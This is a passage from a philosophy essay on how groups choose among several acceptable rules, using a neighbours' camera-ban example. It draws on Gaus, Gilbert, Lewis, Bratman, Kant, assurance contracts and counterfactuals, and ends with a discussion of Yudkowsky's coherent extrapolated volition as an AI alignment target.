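That seems a good reason not to blame the fifth neighbour, but it doesn't show that a sick neighbour has no claim on him. It also gives a large advantage to whoever is content with no rule. The self-organising version weakens his veto, since the other four could adopt the rule among themselves. But he would still owe nothing, and a sick neighbour might need him in particular, perhaps because he owns the only car. Scanlon's objection seems to succeed for duties to help others. It has less force for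 the filming rules, because all five neighbours already prefer either rule to none and convergence only has to choose between the two.

David Enoch criticises Gaus on different grounds in *The Disorder of Public Reason* (2013). Gaus reports that Enoch considers Ann and Ben's fight over who is morally right a distinct improvement on Gaus's own account. This view has some appeal. When Ann tells Ben that it is wrong to film people at their own front doors, she is appealing to their privacy, not claiming a right to command him. If his values lead him to ignore their privacy, she seems to have a reason to argue with him, and she need not find a rule that his values already support.

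Gaus answers that moral demands come not directly from morality but from other people, who use their views of morality to demand that we act as they see fit. These demands come with resentment and punishment, so whoever makes them has to show that the other person has reason to accept them. This is a plausible account of when people may hold one another responsible, but it does not follow that filming is permissible until Ben has reason to accept a rule against it. Ann can believe that he acts wrongly and still think she is in no position to punish him. Gaus leaves some room for this, because he limits his theory to social morality and allows that other parts of morality are personal.

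According to Scanlon, Enoch thinks some of his own objections also apply to Scanlon's theory, because it too relies on an idealised notion of justifiability to others. Idealisation is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid ordering people about. If Ben rejects the ban, he may not feel any freer when Ann tells him that a better-informed Ben would accept it. Gaus tries to limit the problem by keeping idealisation moderate. As Vallier explains, the theorist corrects some of a person's ignorance and faulty inferences but does not attribute to him reasons that he could not recognise as his own. With less idealisation, more people will keep views that rule out otherwise good proposals, so the eligible set may shrink.

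### Voting on the eligible rules

In *Aggregating out of Indeterminacy*, Brian Kogelmann accepts that deliberation leaves several rules but rejects Gaus's way of choosing among them. He argues that we can choose among them using social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective choice. He thinks this approach can avoid the worries that led Gaus to give up such methods.

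Gaus's regress is still a serious obstacle. Suppose the eligible rules are now the total ban, the doorbell exception and a ban that covers only the stairwell.

| Neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Total ban | Doorbell exception | Stairwell ban |
| Two | Stairwell ban | Doorbell exception | Total ban |
| One | Doorbell exception | Total ban | Stairwell ban |

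If they vote on the rules in pairs, the doorbell exception beats each of the others by three votes to two. If they instead drop the rule with the fewest first choices, which is the exception, and then vote between the remaining two, the total ban wins by three to two. Both methods are reasonable, but the two neighbours who most want the total ban have reason to favour the second, and the other three the first.

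A defender of voting could say that all five neighbours would rather use either method than have no rule. But then they have to choose from an eligible set of voting methods. If the building already had an accepted way of voting, they could use that, but then actual convergence would have picked the procedure.

Common voting methods nevertheless count everyone's ranking equally, whereas Gaus's process of convergence favours people who act early, influence many others or refuse to compromise. Where a group already accepts a voting method, using that method therefore seems better than waiting for a rule to emerge.

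### When history picks a bad rule

That bias matters because people may converge on a rule that is eligible but unfair. Suppose one rule for sharing the courtyard is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben, another is worth 5 to each, and having no rule is worth nothing to either. Both rules are eligible, and neither is better for everyone. If Ann's family has long dominated the building, the residents may well have settled on the first. On Gaus's account, that is then the justified rule, and Ann can hold Ben to it.

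Gaus can reply that these values are supposed to reflect everything Ben cares about, including fairness. If the first rule were unfair enough, Ben would prefer no rule, so the first rule would not be eligible. This protects Ben if he can manage without a rule. But the worse off he would be without one, the more unfairness he has reason to put up with. Gaus's claim that no eligible rule is impartially better than another is persuasive for the ban and the doorbell exception, but much less so here.

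Gaus does allow for reform. He discusses cases in which people urgently need to change a rule, and notes that the state can use its power to move a society away from an oppressive convention. He adds that the same power can move a society to any convention, justified or not.

Gaus also values the disagreement that remains after people converge on a rule, because those who still believe the rule is second-best preserve the alternatives. He compares a society that keeps only one moral view to a farm that grows only one crop. For example, strict rules against sex outside marriage may have served important purposes before effective contraception and antibiotics, though they limited freedom. Because dissidents in the nineteenth century had already argued for greater sexual freedom, their societies could adjust more quickly when circumstances changed.

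Increasing returns also favor the rule that people already follow, so believing in an alternative may not be enough to bring it about. Suppose all ten residents of the larger building have followed the doorbell exception for years, although six of them think the ban is better by 4 points and value each companion at 1 point. Each of the six would switch only if at least three others already followed the ban, so nobody goes first. But if all six switched together, each would have five companions and no reason to go back, and Clara, Dev, Esther and Farid would then join them one by one.

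## The view that joint commitment picks one

The six residents who prefer the ban need a way to switch together, such as meeting in the hall and agreeing to follow it from Monday. On a view that draws on Margaret Gilbert's work, an act like this settles which of several possible rules a group has.

### What makes a commitment joint

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) starts from personal decisions. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim, because she hasn't changed her mind. Her decision gives her sufficient reason to go there, other things being equal. But she can cancel it whenever she likes, so it doesn't bind her very firmly.

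A joint commitment constrains two or more people as one. They create it when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and it is common knowledge that they have all done so. If Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes, they are jointly committed to dancing. Bob can ask without knowing her answer, because he isn't committed to anything until she says yes. This avoids the neighbours' circle, in which each had to know what the others accepted before deciding.

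Since the parties create the commitment together, no one can cancel it alone unless they have agreed otherwise. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert imagines José and Marta walking to the bank. If José announces halfway that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked her first. Patty and Fred, by contrast, walk up Fifth Avenue together only for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop when she wants. The neighbours could give themselves a similar exit by committing to the ban for a trial month.

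Marta can also demand that José keep walking, and rebuke him if he doesn't. A passer-by is not obviously in a position to do either. Gilbert explains that Marta is a co-author of the commitment. She helped determine what both of them ought to do, so in a sense she is demanding something that is hers. She can have the standing to make this demand without being justified in making it, for example if it would be kinder to ask José whether his leg hurts.

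Standing matters here because people who accept a rule treat it as a fair basis for demands on others. If Ben puts up a camera after all five neighbours have committed to the ban, Ann can object as a party to the commitment, even if the camera never films her.

### Convention and shared intention

The philosopher David Lewis thought people could share a rule without committing to anything. In one example from *Convention* (1969), a town's telephone exchange cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. The residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. On Lewis's account, such a regularity is a convention if people conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do, although another regularity would have worked. All this must also be common knowledge.

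An agreement can start a convention by giving people matching expectations, but precedent can do so just as well. So for Lewis, commitment adds nothing essential to convergence. He thought people would usually disapprove of someone who broke a convention, because that person disappoints others and acts against their own preferences. Gilbert doubts that this is enough, because even if Ben morally ought to do what Ann expects, it doesn't follow that Ann has the standing to demand it.

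Michael Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* takes a position between these two. People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another to avoid collisions, but they aren't walking together. Bratman thinks interlocking personal intentions can make the difference between this and acting together. Suppose Ann and Ben share an intention to keep the courtyard free of cameras. Each intends that they do this together, partly through the other's intention, and that their more detailed plans fit together. Each will keep the intention if and only if the other does, and all this is largely out in the open between them.

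Ordinary norms of planning then apply to each of them. If Ann intends that they both keep the courtyard free of cameras, it would be irrational for her to make plans that prevent Ben from doing his part, and she has reason to help him when he needs it. This commitment adds stability and mutual support to convergence, but it doesn't always add obligations. Bratman asks what people owe one another if their joint activity is torture, if one of them coerced the other, or if they have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that there are no obligations. He thinks moral obligations often arise when people act together, but need a separate moral defence.

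Bratman's account is better at explaining why a shared rule lasts than why people came to share it. If Ann and Ben each keep their intention only as long as the other does, there are two fixed points, one in which both have the intention and one in which neither does.

Gilbert and Bratman also disagree about insincere agreements. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert says that walking to the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman replies in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* that their actual intentions would explain a breakdown in coordination. He says the agreement might be grounds for criticising both of them, but it doesn't give them a shared intention.

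The neighbours could likewise commit to the ban while each planned to hide a camera. The commitment would determine which rule they owed it to one another to follow, but not which rule they actually followed. For it to determine both, enough people have to intend to keep it, or at least comply when others rebuke them for breaking it.

### Whose commitment decides

The original five neighbours would accept the filming rule if at least 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4 others did, which left three solutions: nobody accepts, the first three accept, or everybody accepts. Suppose the first neighbour commits to accepting the rule whatever the others do. The second then accepts, and so does the third. The last two each need four others and have only three, so the process stops. "Nobody" is no longer a solution, but "the first three" and "everybody" remain.

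If the fourth neighbour makes the same commitment, the first two join her because each needs only one other person. The third then joins, and the fifth has the four others he needs, so "everybody" is the only solution left.

A commitment to refuse can be equally decisive, as the table shows.

| Who commits | Solutions left if they commit to accepting | Solutions left if they commit to refusing |
|---|---|---|
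| First or second neighbour | First three; everybody | Nobody |
| Third neighbour | First three; everybody | Nobody; first two |
| Fourth or fifth neighbour | Everybody | Nobody; first three |

The neighbours who are hardest to win over can do most to bring about universal acceptance, because the group is likely to stall without them. The first two neighbours can do most to prevent any acceptance, because the others depend on them to start.

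The fourth neighbour might not make the commitment. If she knows everyone's threshold, she can work out that all the others will join her, so her own condition will be met. But her threshold shows only how she would respond to the others, not which solution she prefers. She might prefer to have no rule and be willing to accept one only because holding out against four people would be unfair. In that case she has no reason to start the process.

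She also takes a risk. If the third neighbour's threshold were really 4, only the first two would join her, and she would have committed herself to a rule that two of the others reject.

A joint commitment removes this risk because it takes effect only once everyone it is meant to include has expressed readiness. All five people could commit together, but two may be enough. If the fourth and fifth commit jointly, the other three follow, whereas if the first and second do, the group may still stop at three.

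### Committing to a judge

People can also commit to accepting somebody's decisions before they know what those decisions will be. In one of Gilbert's examples, Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they will go, and he agrees. Tom's choice can then commit them both. Several classic social contract theories rely on such commitments.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has each person authorise a sovereign on condition that the others do the same. He compares people who disagree about what reason requires to people who disagree about a sum. Each thinks their own reasoning is right, so they will fight or never settle the matter unless they accept an arbitrator's answer. The sovereign decides what belongs to whom and which actions are unjust. Subjects commit in advance to nearly all of these decisions but keep the right to defend their own lives.

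John Locke gives the judge a narrower job. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), people already have natural rights, but they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and a reliable way to enforce judgements. They are also biased in their own cases. They therefore make the community an umpire that applies standing rules to everyone. Idealisation would remove part of Locke's reason for an umpire, because impartial people wouldn't favour themselves.

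Immanuel Kant's argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) survives idealisation better, because it doesn't depend on anybody being selfish or biased. Suppose Ann and Ben each want to respect the other's part of the courtyard but sincerely disagree about where the boundary lies. Whoever enforces their own line subjects the other to their private judgement, yet each has a right to do what seems right and good to them without deferring to the other's opinion. Kant says that even good people in this position lack justice, because no judge has the authority to settle their disagreement about rights.

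Kant adds that nobody has to respect other people's possessions without some assurance that they will respect hers. Each person may therefore make her acceptance conditional on theirs, even if nobody fears anyone else. Kant thinks only a public authority that binds everyone can give this assurance, so people have a duty to live under one and may force others to join them. His argument is persuasive for boundaries, which people could reasonably draw in different places. It is much weaker for assault, since Ann doesn't need a judge to tell her that she may not hit Ben.

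### Choosing the procedure

Choosing a judge can raise the same problem as choosing a rule. Suppose the neighbours consider letting the caretaker choose between the ban and the doorbell exception. If each would accept the caretaker's ruling only if the other four did, universal acceptance and universal refusal of the caretaker are both solutions. If they would be equally willing to toss a coin on the same terms, universal acceptance of the coin toss is a third. They could vote on whether to use the caretaker or the coin, but they would first have to agree to vote. This regress led Gaus to give up on procedures.

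Ganghof (2012), in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, asks where the regress might stop. Gaus had argued in 1996 for procedures that make it hard to pass laws, because he thought imposing an unjustified law is worse than failing to pass a justified one. Ganghof replies that if everybody agrees which laws are eligible, there is no unjustified law to guard against, since everyone prefers each eligible law to having no law. Gaus had also said that political inequality needs conclusive justification, so Ganghof concludes that majority rule is the default if people can reasonably disagree about whether some votes should have more effect than others.

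A default is a good way to end a regress because nobody has to choose it. But it works only for people who already accept equality as the starting point, and Ganghof allows that Gaus could reject it. Accepting equality also leaves a choice among procedures that treat everyone equally. The neighbours' two voting methods both counted everyone equally but produced different winners.

Kant stops the regress by holding that people should obey the authority they actually have, however it came to power. This would settle the matter in a building with an established residents' committee. But then history determines who the judge is, much as it determines the rule on Gaus's account.

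It may still be easier to agree on a judge than on a rule, because one commitment can settle many disputes and people often don't know in advance who will win them. A neighbour who expects to lose the vote on cameras may expect to win the one on bicycles. This advantage disappears if the same people expect to lose every time.

### Pledges that wait for others

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Crowdfunding often works this way, and backers get their money back if the project misses its target. The fourth neighbour could sign a statement that she accepts the filming rule if all the others sign too, so she would not risk accepting it with only two of them.

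However, if nobody else is going to sign, one signature makes no difference, so "nobody signs" can still be an equilibrium. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay those who had signed if the pledge failed. Suppose all five signatures are necessary and every neighbour wants the rule. Each then does better by signing whatever the others do, because her signature brings in the rule if they all sign and gets her the payment if any of them doesn't. Everyone signing is therefore the only equilibrium, though someone has to put up the money and decide which rule to offer.

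Conditional pledges can also help where an unconditional commitment would fail. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, so someone who commits to cooperating unconditionally lets the other take advantage. As *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, a commitment to cooperate only if the other does can solve this problem. Separate pledges of this kind can together be equivalent to one joint commitment. For example, some US states have passed laws to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have done the same.

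If everyone's pledge depends on everyone else's, the group needs a way to work out which pledges take effect. Nigel Howard's 1971 work on conditional commitments avoided this difficulty because, according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), only one player at a time could make such a commitment. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) describes a mechanism that lets everyone make them at once. Each person states how much they will contribute for every combination of contributions from the others, and may not offer less when the others give more. The mechanism then puts into effect the largest contributions consistent with all these statements.

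For the neighbours, this means choosing the largest fixed point of the acceptance map. If they registered their thresholds, the result would be that everyone accepts. Their agreement to a mechanism that selects the largest fixed point would rule out the other two solutions.

But people still have to decide what to pledge. Suppose each hour one neighbour works on the courtyard is worth 1 to each of the five, and working *q* hours reduces that neighbour's own payoff by *q*²/2. Without pledges, each works one hour and ends up with 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If each works five hours, each gets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, the most they can get by working equal hours. They can sustain this if each pledges to work five hours if all the others work at least five, and one hour otherwise.

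They can also get stuck at three hours. If everyone makes the same kind of pledge, but for three hours instead of five, each gets 15 − 4.5 = 10.5. Someone who pledges less brings everyone back to one hour, and someone who pledges more does extra work without getting more from the others. To do better, they have to change their pledges together.

The 2025 paper therefore also asks which outcomes are stable when groups can change their pledges jointly. An outcome is stable in this sense exactly when no group could do better for all its members if everyone outside it went back to doing only what they would have done without pledges. This rules out the three-hour pledges but may still leave many outcomes. In an example with three countries that cut their emissions, the stable outcomes form a whole surface, and simulated countries that kept revising their pledges ended up at different points on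 it. Conditional pledges can help people avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone, but they are much less helpful for deciding how to share the burden.

*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino 2024) builds conditional commitments into a voting method called Maximal Partial Consensus, which draws on Granovetter's thresholds. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 50 means the voter approves the option if fewer than 50 per cent of all voters do not approve it. For each option, the method finds the largest group of voters whose conditions are all met. It then draws one ballot at random, and the option approved on that ballot with the most approvals overall wins.

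Suppose three neighbours want the total ban, two want the doorbell exception, and someone suggests a compromise that allows cameras to record only when a visitor rings. Each neighbour values their favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.8 and the other side's favourite at 0. The vote could then go as follows:

1. Everyone rates their own favourite 100, the compromise 10 and the remaining option 0.
2. If all five approve the compromise, nobody is withholding approval, so everyone's condition is met.
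3. The compromise has five approvals, the ban three and the exception two. Whichever ballot is drawn, the compromise wins.
4. If one neighbour changed her rating of the compromise to 0, 20 per cent of voters would not approve it. The other four would then withdraw their approval too.
5. A random ballot would choose the ban with probability 60 per cent and the exception with probability 40 per cent. That is worth at most 0.6 to anyone, so no one gains by withdrawing support from the compromise.

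Under ordinary majority voting, the three could simply have imposed the ban.

This view depends heavily on voters being able to approve several options. If each neighbour could vote for only one rule, everybody choosing the ban and everybody choosing the exception could both be solutions, with neither larger than the other. Heitzig and colleagues note that there can be several maximal solutions when voters set conditions on where their single vote goes. Their method avoids this by applying the conditions to approval and, when there is no consensus, leaving the choice partly to chance.

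People also have to accept the method before it can settle anything. When Heitzig and colleagues asked participants in an experiment to choose between the researchers' method and plurality voting, those in the majority strongly preferred majority-based voting. The regress arises here too, since people's views about a procedure can depend on what they expect to get from it. Heitzig and colleagues recommend such methods for frequent decisions of modest importance, where someone who loses once will soon have another chance.

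### Who puts a rule forward

Even without a formal procedure, someone has to propose a rule before people can commit to it. If Ann expresses readiness to commit to the ban and Ben to the exception, they have no joint commitment to either. They have to express readiness for the same rule, so they face another coordination game. The ban might come up first because it is simpler, or because the landlord prefers it. A critic can then say that people settled on the ban because it was salient or because the landlord had power, and that their joint commitment only made the choice final.

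This seems to explain why the group chose the ban over the exception, but it doesn't follow that the commitment made no difference. Even if all six residents who preferred the ban had seen that it was the obvious alternative, none of them would have switched first. Once they have committed themselves, none of them can reopen the question simply by pointing out that another rule would be just as good. Salience alone would not give Ann standing to complain if Ben did so.

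A more serious worry is the power of whoever proposes first. Suppose Ann's family proposes the courtyard rule that is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Ben gets nothing without a rule, so he may well accept. If he had proposed first, he might have got the equal division. The neighbours could take turns proposing or draw lots for who goes first, but they would have to agree to that procedure too.

### When a commitment deserves respect

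On Gilbert's view, an agreement gives the parties the standing to make demands on one another, whatever they agreed to do and whatever the circumstances. She doesn't claim that a joint commitment makes a rule fair. People who commit to a wrongful goal have this standing too, although they probably shouldn't make the demands or comply with them. Even a coerced agreement binds in this sense. Hobbes went further and held that fear alone doesn't invalidate a covenant, so people who submit to a conqueror to save their lives are obliged to obey him.

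A group could therefore jointly commit to the rule that gives Ann 9 and Ben 1, or to compulsory filming. Ann would then have the standing to rebuke Ben, but that wouldn't show that Ben has good moral reason to comply. A theorist who wants to claim that a rule is justified needs another test, such as Scanlon's comparison of reasons or Gaus's eligible set.

Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, offers a test for norms that people already have. She says a norm exists when enough people publicly believe in a requirement and robustly intend it to serve as a general standard. Each person can hold these commitments separately. Respecting people includes respecting their commitments if these are authentic, permissible and not too burdensome to respect, though weightier obligations can override this duty.

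One of Laura Valentini's examples is a camper who leaves a cooking pot outside his tent for the day. Another camper borrows the pot without asking, cooks lunch, then washes the pot and puts it back. The borrower has done no damage, but she seems to have wronged him. If property is a matter of convention, Valentini argues, we can explain this only if the convention has moral force of its own. More familiar principles explain less than they seem to. A duty not to endanger people gives no reason to stop at a red light on an empty road, and a duty to meet expectations gives no reason to tip a waiter who knows that this customer never tips.

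Valentini's conditions help with the cases that Gilbert's account leaves open. If the neighbours support a rule only because someone has threatened them, their commitment isn't authentic and gives nobody a duty to respect it. Valentini's account also covers people who never took part in a joint commitment. If a sixth neighbour moves in after the others have settled on the ban, she hasn't expressed readiness to join their commitment, so on Gilbert's account they don't yet have standing to rebuke her under it. On Valentini's account, she may already have a duty to respect the ban, for the same reason that a visitor to a Hindu temple should take off their shoes.

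Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that people have such a duty and that Valentini has specified informative conditions for it. The authenticity condition does seem hard to apply. Valentini counts a commitment as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on reflection, but people raised with an oppressive custom may not feel alienated from it. The permissibility requirement rules out many of these customs, but only if we can already tell that they are wrong.

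Respect for commitments also does not determine which rule to adopt before the neighbours have settled on one. If three of them are committed to the ban and two to the exception, and all five commitments are authentic and permissible, the commitments on both sides deserve respect.

These limits matter less if a rule's fairness and a group's commitment to it play different roles. Nieswandt's earlier work on conventionalism suggests how they might. If I promise to mow your lawn, I have to mow it because I promised you. My promise may bind me only because promising is beneficial in general, but those benefits are not the reason I owe you this. If I don't turn up, I wrong you, not everyone who benefits from promising. Similarly, the ban may have to be fair before it can bind Ben, but his doorbell camera wrongs Ann because the neighbours committed to the ban. If they had committed to the exception,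 the ban would have been just as fair, but she would have had no complaint.

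## Whether an imagined agreement can include the choice between equilibria

If five real neighbours can settle on the ban by committing to it, a theorist might hope to make their meeting unnecessary. She could imagine idealised versions of them meeting, work out which rule they would commit to, and report the result. On Gaus's and Gilbert's views, people have to actually settle on a rule, but she can imagine idealised people doing whatever real people do to settle on one. Whether this helps depends on how she works out what the idealised people would do.

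### Three ways to work out the result

She could idealise one neighbour at a time while holding the others' acceptance at its present level. With the filming rule's thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, there were three fixed points: nobody accepts, the first three do, or everybody does. This method favours the status quo because, if a building is already at one of these points, the result is always the same point.

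If the building is not in equilibrium, the neighbours' answers may be inconsistent. If only the first neighbour accepts the rule now, she would withdraw and the second would join. The theorist would then have to report that only the second neighbour would accept the rule, although he would accept it only if someone else did too.

Solving for everyone at once avoids this problem, because each person's answer then takes account of everyone else's. But this method returns all three fixed points and gives no way to choose among them.

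To get a single answer, she could simulate a process in which the idealised neighbours reconsider one at a time, in random order, until nobody wants to change.

| Who accepts at the start | Where the process ends |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody accepts |
| First neighbour only | Nobody accepts, or the first three do (equally likely) |
| First four | The first three accept, or everybody does (equally likely) |
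| Everybody | Everybody accepts |

When only the first neighbour accepts, she withdraws if she reconsiders before the second does, and nobody else then has a reason to join. If the second reconsiders first, he joins her and the third neighbour follows. The neighbours' values and information are the same in every row, so all the differences in the results come from the starting point, the order and chance.

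If every imagined neighbour's first choice is for everybody to accept, letting them make a joint commitment helps them reach that outcome. It does not help them choose between the total ban and the doorbell exception, because somebody has to propose one of them, and in a simulation the theorist decides who speaks first.

She also has to decide when to stop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they interact with AI systems, measures whether a person endorses a course of events by the preferences that person has at the end, so the answer depends on the time horizon. A neighbour might endorse the ban after a year and regret it after ten.

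Even one person's reflection may have several possible results. Stuart Armstrong points out in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that someone revising her moral views stops when those views give her no further urge to change them. Many sets of views could meet that standard, and a small early error could lead her to a very different one. Someone trying to reconcile respect for traditional cultures with individual freedom could drop one of these values, find the task much easier, and never regain the value she dropped. Her final views would be stable, but only in the sense that, judged by those same views, nothing needed changing. If reflection works like this, the thresholds may depend on the path the theorist took in idealising each neighbour.

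### What "they would agree" means

Suppose some simulations end in the total ban and other, equally good ones end in the doorbell exception. Is it true that the neighbours would agree on the ban? Philosophers often analyse claims about what would happen using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if *A* were so, *C* would be so" is true if, among the worlds where *A* holds, *C* holds in the ones most similar to ours.

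David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both defended analyses of this kind but disagreed about ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that Lewis took from Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. It doesn't seem true that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, or that if they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French. Lewis concluded that worlds where both are Italian and worlds where both are French are equally close to ours, and that both claims are false. Stalnaker did not allow ties. He thought that our notion of similarity is vague, and that some ways of making it precise make the first claim true while others make the second true. Both claims are therefore indeterminate, though one or the other is true however we make similarity precise.

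Their accounts give different verdicts on the neighbours:

| Claim about the idealised neighbours | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| They would agree on the ban | False | Indeterminate |
| They would agree on the exception | False | Indeterminate |
| They would agree on the ban or the exception | True | True |
| Either they would agree on the ban, or they would agree on the exception | False | True |

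Suppose Ann tells Ben to take down his doorbell camera because they would all have agreed on the ban. On Lewis's account, her premise is false. On Stalnaker's, it is not determinately true, although Ben can't truthfully deny it either. On both accounts, it is still true that they would agree on one rule or the other. She can use this to argue against compulsory filming and against having no rule, but not against Ben's camera.

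On Lewis's account, she can also truthfully say that they *might* agree on the ban. Ben can say the same about the exception, so this does not help her either.

Judgments about probability give some support to Stalnaker. If nobody ever flips a certain fair coin, most people would say there is a 50 per cent chance that it would have landed heads. This is hard to explain if the claim that it would have landed heads is false. But even if there is a 50 per cent chance that the neighbours would have agreed on the ban, that is a weak basis for demanding that Ben comply with it.

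A theorist could deny that there is a tie. If the lobby already has a notice forbidding cameras, worlds where the idealised neighbours start with that notice in place may be more like ours than worlds where they start afresh. "They would agree on the ban" could then be true on both accounts, but only because someone once put up a notice. The theorist would have to explain why that accident should count when idealisation removes so many others.

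### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky faces this problem most openly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asks what a superintelligent AI should do, given that people's current wishes may be mistaken. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, while his "volition" is to have box B. The AI would work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where their extrapolated volitions agreed.

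Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolated people must have "grown up farther together". People influence one another, sometimes for the better, so the AI must extrapolate their interaction rather than what each would become if they made all their decisions alone. His proposal is therefore to simulate a process, and the result could depend on where the process starts and on chance.

He calls the unpredictability of an extrapolation its "spread", as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He calls inconsistency "muddle". His example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain that he wanted one if he didn't. This has no fixed point, because neither outcome matches what the person would want given that outcome. Ann and Ben have the same problem when she would accept a rule only if he did and he would accept it only if she didn't.

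Several fixed points would create spread, but so would a lack of information or computing power. The two causes need different responses, because a better computer might predict whether someone will want a banana but could not reduce the neighbours' three fixed points to one.

Where humanity's course is still open, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open, "waiting for our decision". If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should suspend its work or shut down safely instead of guessing. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity "wants" in the relevant sense. Designers could try more than one plausible definition of "want" to see whether any gives a coherent answer, as long as they try only a few and none of them forces people to agree. But even with a short list, if one definition led to the ban and another to the exception, the designers would decide the result by choosing which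 to try first.

Yudkowsky has reason to hope for a good deal of agreement, since better information and clearer thinking should remove disagreements that rest on mistakes. He also thinks it may be easier to predict what a whole population would want than what any one person would. That is plausible if people's answers vary independently, because individual differences then tend to cancel out, but it is less plausible if people respond to one another. In Brock and Durlauf's model, the same population could end up with about 7 or 93 per cent accepting a rule, and a larger population would not remove that difference.

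Yudkowsky is more relaxed about the procedure itself. The AI could rewrite the method by which it extrapolates people's volitions, and different initial methods might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He says that any of them will do if it gives people a good place to live, and jokes about rolling thirteen dice to set the program's random numbers. So chance may determine how the AI works out what people want, even though he doesn't want the AI to decide what they want where that is still open. The method affects which wishes count as coherent, and therefore which options stay open, even if a defender could reply that every regress of procedures has to stop somewhere.

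Yudkowsky has continued to hold that the AI should not break ties. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong that users last edited in April 2026, quotes him as saying that "coherent" does not mean people's volitions will necessarily cohere. He says the AI should act only on the parts that do, and where there are "multiple attractors" it should keep acceptable options open and not decide for itself. The entry still lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge.

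Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and fuller account, describes the proposal as far too difficult for the first advanced AI. The proposal is mainly useful as an aim that people could agree on before they know the result, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron could agree on an experiment. The account also changes the advice about what to do if people's volitions fail to cohere. If this happens only in some places, the AI should ignore those places. If it happens everywhere, the designers have probably defined volition badly.

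Some critics reject the search for a common endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the "thick" moralities of their particular cultures, and that groups with different moralities can live together without discovering an underlying shared goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint and instead addresses many actors who pursue many goals. This criticism is a good reason not to build an AI that expects a single answer. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's instruction to act only on what coheres, although it suggests that the AI might have little to act on.

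### Probability, common ground and actual choice

A theorist could choose between the equilibria by taking the most probable outcome, but which outcome is most probable depends on how the theorist assumes the neighbours start. Suppose the five neighbours are equally likely to start from any of the 32 patterns of acceptance and then reconsider one at a time in random order. They end with only the first three accepting about 56 per cent of the time, with everybody accepting about 23 per cent, and with nobody accepting about 21 per cent. If they always started with nobody accepting, they would be certain to end with nobody accepting.

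Even a reliable probability that people would come to value something may not justify promoting it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doubts that this is a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, though it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying cheesecake. He thinks preventing something should generally require less agreement than bringing it about.

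Averaging the outcomes is worse, because in Brock and Durlauf's model the average of the two stable outcomes is the unstable one, where the population would not stay. *Justice After Identity* (2026), which discusses language models and justice, also warns that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of judgements based on incompatible values.

Ranking the outcomes by their merits is more promising. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) considers people who adjust their moral judgements, principles and background theories until they fit together. Critics object that people can reach several equally coherent sets of beliefs this way. Defenders answer that we can compare the sets by their simplicity, scope and explanatory power, as scientists compare theories. This could settle some ties, but the outcome would then depend on those standards, and the theorist would have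 to defend them without appealing to the agreement. The standards also seem unlikely to show whether the ban or the exception is better.

Another reply is to act only on what all the outcomes share. In Arbital's example, people coherently want not to be killed by a rogue AI but disagree about pizza toppings, so a friendly AI should protect their lives and leave the toppings to them. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should have, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs them. People's different values would govern what lies above the floor. The floor would hold even if idealised people favoured some kindly deception. It is therefore more secure than coherent extrapolated volition, but its authority doesn't come from what people would agree to.

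Common ground works well for pizza because one person's topping need not affect anyone else, but it works less well for rules that people have to share. The total ban forbids every camera, and the doorbell exception forbids every camera except one that sees only the doormat. If the theorist enforces only what both rules forbid, she is enforcing the doorbell exception, which is what Ben wants. If having no rule is also a possible outcome, the outcomes have no prohibition in common, and she can enforce nothing.

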